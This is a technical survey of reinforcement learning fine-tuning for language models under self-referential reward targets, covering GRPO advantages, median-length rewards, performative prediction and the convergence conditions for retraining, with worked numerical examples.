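# Stability of reward targets defined by the model's own outputs

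## Rewards measured against the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers adapt a language model after its initial training on text. A training program, or trainer, gives the model a prompt, assigns its response a number called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from outside the model, such as from an answer key. Often, though, the trainer calculates part of the reward from the model's other answers, using their average score, their median length, or the answer that most of them share. A threshold, label or comparison calculated this way is a self-referential target. Unlike a fixed answer key, it changes whenever the model does, which raises the question of whether training settles at all and, if so, where.

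### From samples to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The model is therefore a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Sampling draws a response from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The reward function $R(x,y)$ scores the response, and the usual aim is to maximize the average reward $J(\theta)$.

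The trainer cannot differentiate through a maths checker or a human rating, but it does not need to. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard formula, which underlies the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The trainer samples some responses, multiplies each direction by that response's reward, averages the results, and takes a small step. A negative reward reverses the direction, making the response less likely. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that this looks like ordinary supervised learning with a weight on each example, except that the model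 being trained wrote the examples.

Raw rewards are poor weights. If every response to a prompt earns between 9 and 10, the trainer pushes up whatever it happens to sample, and the small differences that matter drown in the noise. The remedy is to compare responses to the same prompt. The trainer samples a group of $G$ of them, often 8 or 16, and scores them together. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does this by turning the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into

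$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The number $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and it takes the place of the reward in the update. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, describe group-relative updates as the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. Part of the appeal is cost, since older methods train a second network just to predict the reward.

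If a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets two right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent.

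Most versions of GRPO add a brake, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses a form in which the trainer maximizes the advantage-weighted term minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily. The reference model and an answer key are both anchors, meaning parts of the training signal that do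 not depend on the current policy.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that standard GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, so dividing by $\sigma$ rescales the reward but not the penalty. Apart from the step size, this is equivalent to using undivided rewards with a penalty coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, cite earlier work with this result and add that $\sigma$ falls as the policy concentrates on one answer. The pull towards the reference model therefore weakens relative to the reward as the policy narrows. Some trainers omit the penalty, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments.

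### Subtracting the average is harmless

GRPO already measures each response against the model's own outputs, since $\bar r$ comes from the same policy and rises as the policy improves. For ordinary rewards, this does not change the training objective.

A baseline is a number $b$ that the trainer subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. Suppose $b$ does not depend on the response $y$ that it is helping to score. Its contribution to the expected update is then

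$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$$= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so changing the parameters cannot change the sum. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to groups of responses. The baseline for response $i$ can depend on the other responses in any way without biasing the gradient, because the trainer draws them independently of response $i$.

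The group average seems to break the condition, as it includes $r_i$ itself. Let $b_i$ be the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses, which is a legitimate baseline. Then $\bar r = \big(r_i + (G-1)b_i\big)/G$, and a line of algebra gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

With eight responses, the two differ by a factor of 7/8 for every response, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates. So a quantity can be computed from the policy's own outputs and change at every step without changing what training converges to. The argument holds only if the baseline is independent of the response, which it isn't when one response affects the rewards of the others. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gives an example in which the reward was for matching a target distribution, and the group mean biased the update where a constant baseline would not have.

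### When the statistic helps to decide the reward

The proof above covers subtracting a statistic of the policy's outputs in the reward calculation, but not using one as a divisor, a label or a comparison.

GRPO's division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of rewards within a group, is the mildest case. Bay and Yearick call it "the only objective-changing step". For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, Davis and Recht show that it replaces the success probability $p$ on each prompt with roughly $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$, so a small gain in $p$ counts for more than twice as much on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. With a single prompt, the best policy stays the same because the function increases with $p$, but the change matters when prompts share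 parameters and raising $p$ on one lowers it on another.

Labels and comparisons drawn from the model's own outputs can change which answer training favors. Suppose the trainer has no answer key and rewards whichever answer is most common in a group of sampled answers. A policy that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time will mostly be rewarded for the wrong answer, and training will tend to make that answer more common. With an answer key, training would make the right answer more common.

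Some notation makes the difference exact. Write the reward as $R(y;\pi_\theta)$, to show that it depends on the policy as well as on the response. By the product rule, the slope of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y;\pi_\theta) = \sum_y R(y;\pi_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta R(y;\pi_\theta).$$

The first sum measures how the responses shift under the current target, and the second measures how the target shifts. A plain policy-gradient update computes only the first. Hwang and Hwang assume this in their model of training, where the reward is "held fixed during differentiation". A policy can therefore be the best one for the target it produces without being the best once its effect on the target is also counted. In the terms of *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), such a policy is performatively stable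 but not performatively optimal.

### Four correct answers

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly four times, in 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. The developer wants shorter answers and considers two rules. The first gives a correct answer a reward of 1 if it has at most 250 tokens and 0 otherwise. The second gives it a reward of 1 if it is no longer than the median length of the model's answers to that prompt, and 0 otherwise.

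The median of these four lengths is 250, so the two rules agree. Both give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. An observer who saw only this update could not tell which rule the trainer was using, but the rules give different rewards for some other groups.

| Lengths of the four correct answers | Within the 250-token limit | Group median | No longer than the median |
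|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 100 and 200 | 250 | 100 and 200 |
| 500, 600, 700, 800 | none | 650 | 500 and 600 |
| 100, 150, 200, 240 | all | 175 | 100 and 150 |
| 40, 60, 80, 90 | all | 70 | 40 and 60 |
| 400, 400, 400, 400 | none | 400 | all |

The second row shows the advantage of the median. If a model's answers all run past 500 tokens, a 250-token limit gives no signal because every answer fails, whereas the median separates longer from shorter answers immediately. The third and fourth rows show the drawback. Once all the answers fit under the fixed limit, they no longer produce a signal and the pressure to shorten them stops. Under the median rule, half the answers still fail however short they have become, so the pressure continues. The average reward stays at one half, so someone watching only the reward curve would conclude that nothing was changing.

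All four answers can meet the fixed limit while keeping different lengths. The median rule is stricter, though the exact condition takes some care. A single group can pass with unequal lengths: 100, 250, 250 and 250 have a median of 250, and none exceeds it. But the trainer keeps drawing new groups. If the policy gives two different lengths any probability at all, it will sooner or later produce three answers of the shorter length and one of the longer, and the longer one will fail. Only a policy whose answers all have the same length passes every time. (With the average in place of the median, equality follows within one group, since numbers cannot all be at or below their own average unless they are equal.)

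The median rule also doesn't specify what that common length should be, since four answers of 400 tokens all pass, and so do four of 40. Whenever a group does split, the failing answers are longer than the passing ones, so the rule only pushes towards shorter answers. Any lower limit on length has to come from something other than the median. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes a reward of this type. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median of the group's correct answers and 0.5 if it was longer, and a wrong answer earned nothing. An answer too short to be correct loses the whole reward, so the correctness requirement counteracts the pressure to shorten, with a strength that depends on how quickly accuracy falls as answers shrink.

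### What the policy and its target can do

Training under a moving target can go four ways. In convergence, the policy and its target approach a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, and stay near it. In oscillation, they overshoot and swing back, and the swings don't die out. In drift, they move together, steadily or at random, with nothing to pull them back. In collapse, the policy loses variety or accuracy as it concentrates on a few responses or on very short ones.

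Convergence does not guarantee a good result, because a collapsed policy can also be a fixed point. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on survey questions, rewarding it for reproducing the spread of human opinion. When they used GRPO with two samples per question, the model settled on the majority answer, as their theory had predicted. The threshold for collapse is partly a matter of convention. Hwang and Hwang count a free-form maths problem as collapsed when a single answer makes up at least 95% of the samples that contain an answer. They contrast this with broad states, in which the policy stays spread over many answers.

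The shape of a training curve also doesn't show what caused it. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) plots average response length for three versions of the reward. Length fell to near zero under ordinary GRPO, grew without bound under the full method minus its length penalty, and stayed within a narrow band under the full method. Neither of the first two runs had a target based on the lengths of the model's own responses, though their curves look as if a runaway length target produced them. Identifying such a target requires checking how the trainer computes the reward. Six kinds of self-referential target are in use: the group average and spread in GRPO, a cutoff that keeps the top fraction of the model's samples, a length limit based on the model's own correct answers, a bonus for differing from the other samples, the majority answer used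 as the answer key, and a win rate against the model's own answers.

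## When retraining on a self-made target settles: performative prediction

Economists encountered the problem of self-made targets almost a century ago, in forecasts that people act on. Since 2020, researchers in a branch of machine learning theory called performative prediction have studied it in models that developers repeatedly retrain. Their results show when retraining converges and how far the final model can be from the best one available.

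### Models that change their own data

A bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such cases with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. In ordinary supervised learning the map is constant. Here it is not, so a bank that retrains on recent defaults is fitting its new model to data that the old model helped to produce. The authors call this loop repeated risk minimization:

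$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Loss}(\theta \mid \theta_t),$$

where $\mathrm{Loss}(\theta \mid \theta_t)$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on data points $z$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. The data come from the old model $\theta_t$, and they stay fixed while the developer searches for the new one.

A self-referential reward fits the same pattern. The policy takes the place of the bank's model, and the data are the policy's sampled responses and the thresholds or labels the trainer computes from them. Unlike the bank, which has to discover how borrowers react, the trainer runs code that specifies how samples turn into a target.

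The framework is the source of the terms "performatively stable" and "performatively optimal", which the previous section introduced. In symbols,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Loss}(\theta \mid \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Loss}(\theta \mid \theta).$$

A stable model stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce. Neither property implies the other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Stability is much easier to check because it requires data from only one model, while checking optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data it would produce.

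Perdomo and colleagues show the gap between the stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. Here $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the effect of the prediction on the outcome. Under squared error, the stable model is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

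When $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = +1$, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Although the optimal model is overconfident, it has the lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining would lower that prediction to 77%, which would make the coin less biased.

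### The condition for settling

Whether the loop converges depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model moves by one unit. Formally, $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\|\theta - \theta'\|$, where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
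- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss in any direction. With a large $\gamma$, the loss rises steeply on all sides of a single minimum.
- The smoothness $L$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. (The original theorem also limits how fast the slope changes with $\theta$, but the argument below does not need that.)

The main theorem is that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable point from any start. The convergence is linear, meaning that each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance at least a thousandfold, but if it is 0.99, halving the distance can take 69 rounds.

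The proof compares retraining from two different starting models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the best model for the data that $\theta$ brings about. At $G(\theta')$, the average loss on the second model's data has zero slope, because $G(\theta')$ is its minimum (setting aside minima on the boundary of the parameter space). On the first model's data, the slope at that same point is at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, since the two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ and each unit of difference changes the slope by at most $L$. But a strongly convex loss has a slope of at least $\gamma$ times the distance to its own minimum, which for the first model's data is $G(\theta)$. Therefore

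$$\gamma\,\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \;\le\; L\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If that factor is below 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem retraining has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the rate cannot be improved under these assumptions, by constructing a problem on which retraining converges no faster. For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which retraining fails without it. In the simplest case, the model is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 that predicts an outcome. The outcome is 0 if $\theta \ge \tfrac12$ and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates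 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and no stable point exists. The sensitivity has no finite value here, because an arbitrarily small change in $\theta$ can flip the outcome. A majority label taken over many samples jumps in a similar way when one answer overtakes another as the most common, but that jump favors the answer that has just moved ahead.

When feedback is weak, the choice between stable and optimal points matters less, because every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, and this bound shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. Here $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves.

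### Why neural networks fall outside the theorem

A strongly convex loss has only one minimum. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs, so the loss almost always has several equally good minima, which violates the assumption of strong convexity. Unless the developer adds a penalty, even linear regression does not quite meet the assumption, because squared error on a single example is flat in every direction of $\theta$ that leaves the prediction unchanged.

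A partial remedy is to require the loss to be strongly convex in the predictions instead of the parameters. Squared error meets this requirement whatever network made the prediction. Building on earlier work, Khorsandi and colleagues prove convergence when $\sqrt{\varepsilon}M/\gamma < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in predictions and $M$ is the steepest slope of the loss. They also found that training on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds raises the limit from 1 to about 1.15, under a somewhat stronger sensitivity assumption. However, the main proof requires the set of available models to be convex, meaning that the average of any two models' predictions is also the output of some model in the set. A network of fixed size does not generally satisfy this requirement either.

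For language models, then, the theorem suggests that stability depends on how strongly the target responds to the policy and on whether anything limits how far the policy moves, but it does not guarantee stability. A simpler model shows both factors.

### A recursion with worked numbers

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* assumes that the average outcome is a sum of two parts, $s + bf$. The stable signal $s$ does not depend on the model, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback from the current prediction $f$. Feedback is positive when predictions fulfill themselves, as when people watch a video because a platform expected them to and displayed it prominently. It is negative when predictions defeat themselves, as when drivers jam the recommended route. If the developer retrains with squared error plus a penalty of $\delta f^2$, the next predictor is

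$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Setting $f_{t+1} = f_t$ gives the fixed point $s/(1+\delta-b)$. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this point by $b/(1+\delta)$. This ratio is the feedback gain, which is how far the next value moves when the current value moves by one unit. Retraining converges from any starting point if the gain is strictly between −1 and 1. The earlier theorem gives the same condition, because $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ equals $|b|/(1+\delta)$ when the feedback only shifts the outcome.

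The table starts each case at 0 with a stable signal of 1.

| Feedback | Penalty | First five predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Rises to 2 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0, 1, 0.2, 0.84, 0.33 | Alternates and settles near 0.56 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | Oscillates outward |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Climbs by 1 each round |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows faster and faster |
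| 1.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | Rises to 2 |

When the feedback is exactly 1, there is no fixed point, because no number equals itself plus 1. The median length rule from the previous section resembles this case, since the median falls as fast as the answers get shorter.

In the last row, once the prediction reaches 2, the average outcome is $1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 4$, so the model predicts half the average outcome. The penalty makes the loop converge by shrinking every prediction, and the result is stable only for the penalized loss. Without the penalty, the fixed point is −2, and retraining from any other starting point moves away from it.

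For this reason, the paper's main claim is about direction, not size. If three videos have stable signals of 1, 2 and 3, the last row's settings give final predictions of 2, 4 and 6, which doubles the scale but keeps the ranking. Rescaling the whole predictor to a fixed size after every round also recovers the direction of the stable signal, under any positive feedback and from almost any start. But unequal feedback can make the ranking wrong. With a penalty of 1, a video with a signal of 1 and feedback of 1.5 settles at 2, while a better video with a signal of 1.5 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 1.

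In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the trainer takes a small step at each update instead of solving the whole problem again. Suppose each update moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the retrained predictor. With no penalty, the gain becomes $1 - \eta(1-b)$. For feedback of −1.2 and half steps, the predictions run 0, 0.5, 0.45, 0.455, and the oscillation has gone. Small steps do nothing for feedback of 1 or more, because the gain then stays at 1 or above whatever the value of $\eta$. Accordingly, the convergence result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* for small gradient steps requires only that $b$ be less than $1+\delta$, with no limit on how negative it can be. Self-reinforcing targets are therefore the more serious danger in fine-tuning, at least as long as the target keeps up with the policy. A lag can bring the oscillation back, as the next section explains. (In this model, two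 successive updates are also enough to estimate $b$.)

### Language models trained on their own text

The same paper applies this reasoning to language models that developers train on a mixture of real and model-generated text. Suppose a share $h$ of each round's text comes from a fixed source with next-token distribution $P^*$, and the rest comes from the current model $P_t$. With unlimited data and perfect training, the next model reproduces the mixture:

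$$P_{t+1} = hP^* + (1-h)P_t.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and $P^*$ by $1-h$. A small share of real text is enough to pull the model toward $P^*$, since the gap halves about every seven rounds even when 10% of the text is real.

The gap can still close if the share of real text declines, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all future rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on close the gap completely, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it forever. Keeping all the old text slows convergence considerably, because each round's additions make up a shrinking share of the pool. If 10% of the additions are real text, the gap shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

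With no real text in the training data, the model does not change, because the generated text already has the model's own distribution. This calculation assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit. Finite samples and imperfect training can make a model lose rare outputs, so the result is consistent with reports that models degrade when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. If a trainer samples answers and reinforces only those that match the majority, the training distribution differs from the model's own, and the policy changes even with unlimited samples.

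### Policies that change their own rewards

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework to an agent whose policy changes both its rewards and how its environment moves from one state to another. A language model answering a single prompt is a simple case in which the prompt is the only state, each possible response is an action, and only the rewards can change.

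Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ earns $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$. Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, $b$ earns more, so retraining moves to always choosing $b$. This is the only stable policy, and its average reward is $\tfrac12$. A policy that chooses $a$ a quarter of the time does better, at $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$. Choosing $a$ earns slightly less than choosing $b$ but raises the reward for $b$, and an update that treats the rewards as fixed accounts only for the first effect.

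To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a quadratic penalty from the reward. The penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. They prove convergence to a stable policy of the penalized problem if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\kappa)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and $\kappa$ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts. The bound is too strict to help in choosing a penalty. At a discount factor of 0.95, the denominator alone multiplies the requirement by 160,000.

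For a single prompt with no later steps, a direct argument shows that a much smaller $\lambda$ is enough. The next policy is the probability distribution closest to $r/\lambda$, where $r$ is the list of rewards. If the rewards move by some distance, the closest distribution moves by at most that distance divided by $\lambda$. Retraining therefore converges whenever $\lambda$, the curvature from the penalty, is larger than $\varepsilon_r$, the sensitivity of the target, as in the original theorem.

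An experiment in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) comes closer to a self-referential reward. The environment had five states and four actions, and the reward for each action was the probability with which the policy chose it. The transitions also depended on the policy. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.5 favored policies that spread their choices across actions. Training started from the uniform policy, which chooses each action a quarter of the time. At that policy, every action earns 0.25 and leads to the same future, so policies differ only in their entropy bonus. The uniform policy gets the largest bonus, which makes it the best response to its own rewards, and repeated retraining never moved away from it.

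Always choosing the same action would earn 1 per step. The entropy bonus adds about 0.69 per step for the uniform policy and nothing for the repetitive one, so their totals are 0.94 and 1. The uniform policy is therefore stable but not optimal. Chen and Huang reached higher values with a method that nudges the policy in random directions and evaluates each nudged policy under the rewards it would produce. This accounts for how the reward changes with the policy, which a plain policy gradient leaves out.

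The better-scoring policy may not be better for the developer. This reward contains no information about which action is good, so a policy can score highly by collapsing onto any single action, and always choosing the first scores as well as always choosing the fourth. When a policy makes its own reward, the performative optimum can be worse for the developer than a stable point with a lower score.

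The name "stable" can also mislead, because retraining from a policy near a performatively stable one need not lead back to it. Suppose a single prompt has two possible answers, with the same own-probability reward and the quadratic penalty in place of the entropy bonus. The 50–50 policy is a fixed point for any $\lambda$. If one answer gets slightly ahead, each round of retraining multiplies its lead by $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$ the lead halves every round, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it doubles until that answer has all the probability. Exact calculation would keep a policy that starts at 50–50 there in both cases, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ any noise would start it moving away.

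### Stability for any distribution map

The convergence results above require either weak feedback or a strong enough penalty. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, assume neither, but their conclusion is weaker. Their argument uses regret, a standard measure in online learning. In each round an algorithm picks a model, a data point arrives, and the model incurs a loss. The regret after $T$ rounds is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than $T$), the average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows.

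Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps achieves this for convex losses, with regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. It does so even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the current model. Data that respond to the model are a special case of such an adversary, so the guarantee holds for every distribution map, including maps with jumps. What it delivers is a stable mixture, a probability distribution $\mu$ over models that satisfies

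$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{Loss}(\theta \mid \theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{Loss}(\theta' \mid \theta) + \alpha.$$

No single replacement would beat the mixture by more than $\alpha$ on the pooled data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that picking one of the $T$ models uniformly at random gives a mixture that meets this bound on average, with $\alpha$ equal to the regret divided by $T$.

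With the jumping outcome, ordinary retraining alternated between extremes. If the developer instead retrains on all past outcomes, not only the latest, the models starting from 0 are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and they converge to 1/2. They do so even though the problem still has no stable model.

The promise is much weaker because a mixture can be nearly stable even when none of its models is. Suppose a developer uses a model that predicts 0.49 half the time and one that predicts 0.51 the other half. The first always brings about the outcome 1 and the second always brings about 0, so each has a squared error of about 0.26. The best single prediction for the pooled outcomes is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.01. But if the developer used only the 0.49 model and retrained it on its own outcomes, its prediction would jump to 1.

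The guarantee thus covers a collection of models, and the training run that produced them may not have settled. To rely on it, a developer would have to keep many versions of a model and pick one at random for each use, whereas a fine-tuning run normally ends with the choice of a single version. Stable solutions can also be poor ones. Farina and Perdomo cite worst-case examples in which the stable solutions have the highest loss of all.

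*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a mixture can be reduced to a single stable model by averaging its parameters, if the mixture meets a slightly stronger definition of stability and $\varepsilon L/\gamma \le 1$. This is the original condition extended to include equality. When the ratio is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

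The method in the second paper also reduces the number of models the developer has to try. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of $1/\alpha$. The new one needs about $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and for high accuracy no method can do much better. Each trial rules out part of the parameter space, and a final calculation assigns weights to the models already tried. This helps a lot when the model is small and can be replaced only a few times a year, as at a bank. A language model with a billion parameters would need at least about a billion trials, far more than fit in any fine-tuning run.

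Another obstacle is that even the weaker guarantee can fail when the loss is not convex. Farina and Perdomo give a one-dimensional example with the loss $1-(z-\theta)^2$ in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee does not extend to language models in general.

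## Noisy updates and lagging thresholds: stochastic approximation

Most of the convergence results above assume plenty of data in each round. In fine-tuning, each small step uses a limited number of sampled responses, and the trainer must also estimate the target from samples. The target may also lag behind the policy, for instance when the trainer uses a running average over recent batches. Stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that approach a solution through many small noisy steps, covers both the sampling noise and the lag.

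### The Robbins–Monro scheme

In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro asked how to find the point where an unknown function $f$ equals zero when every measurement of $f$ contains a random error. Their method moves the current guess a little in the direction of each measurement:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta_k\,\big(f(x_k) + \xi_k\big).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is an error that averages zero. Suppose that $f$ is positive below the solution and negative above it, and that neither $f$ nor the variance of the errors grows too fast. Then $x_k$ converges to the solution if

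$$\sum_k \eta_k = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \eta_k^2 < \infty.$$

The steps must add up to infinity because otherwise the algorithm could stop short of a distant solution. Their squares must have a finite sum to control the noise. Each error adds variance in proportion to $\eta_k^2$, so a finite sum means that the variance still to be added shrinks to zero. Steps of $1/k$ meet both conditions, but steps of $1/k^2$ shrink too quickly and steps of $1/\sqrt{k}$ too slowly. A running average uses steps of $1/k$, since moving $1/k$ of the way towards the $k$th sample gives the average of the first $k$ samples.

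For a self-referential target, let $x$ be a statistic of the policy, such as its average response length. Suppose the update pulls $x$ towards $gx + h$, where $g$ is the feedback gain and $h$ is the anchor. Then $f(x) = gx + h - x$, and for any $g$ below 1 the solution is the fixed point $h/(1-g)$.

When the feedback $g$ is close to 1, the usual steps are too short. With steps of $c/k$, the expected distance from the fixed point shrinks roughly as $k^{-c(1-g)}$. If $g = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, it shrinks as $k^{-0.1}$, the same slow rate as in the earlier example of a model trained on all its accumulated text. With $c = 10$, it shrinks as $1/k$.

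*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) builds this correction into its step sizes. In its "greedy" scheme, the developer updates the model on a single data point and deploys it immediately, so the next data point already reflects the change. If $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1, as in the previous section, the expected squared distance from the stable point falls as $1/k$, the same rate as with data that do not react to the model. The feedback only reduces the effective curvature of the loss from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - \varepsilon L$. When the ratio is 1 or more, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that even gradient descent without noise can fail for every choice of step sizes.

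### Following the average motion

A noisy path is hard to analyze directly, but with small steps it stays close to a smooth one. Let $\tau$ be the sum of the step sizes so far, which serves as a clock. The smooth path then solves the differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = f(x).$$

The noise fades as the step shrinks because the errors largely cancel while the systematic part of the motion accumulates. With a constant step $\eta$, a stretch of the path that takes time $T$ on this clock contains $T/\eta$ updates. Each update adds noise with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single error, so the total variance is about $\eta\sigma^2T$, which goes to zero with $\eta$.

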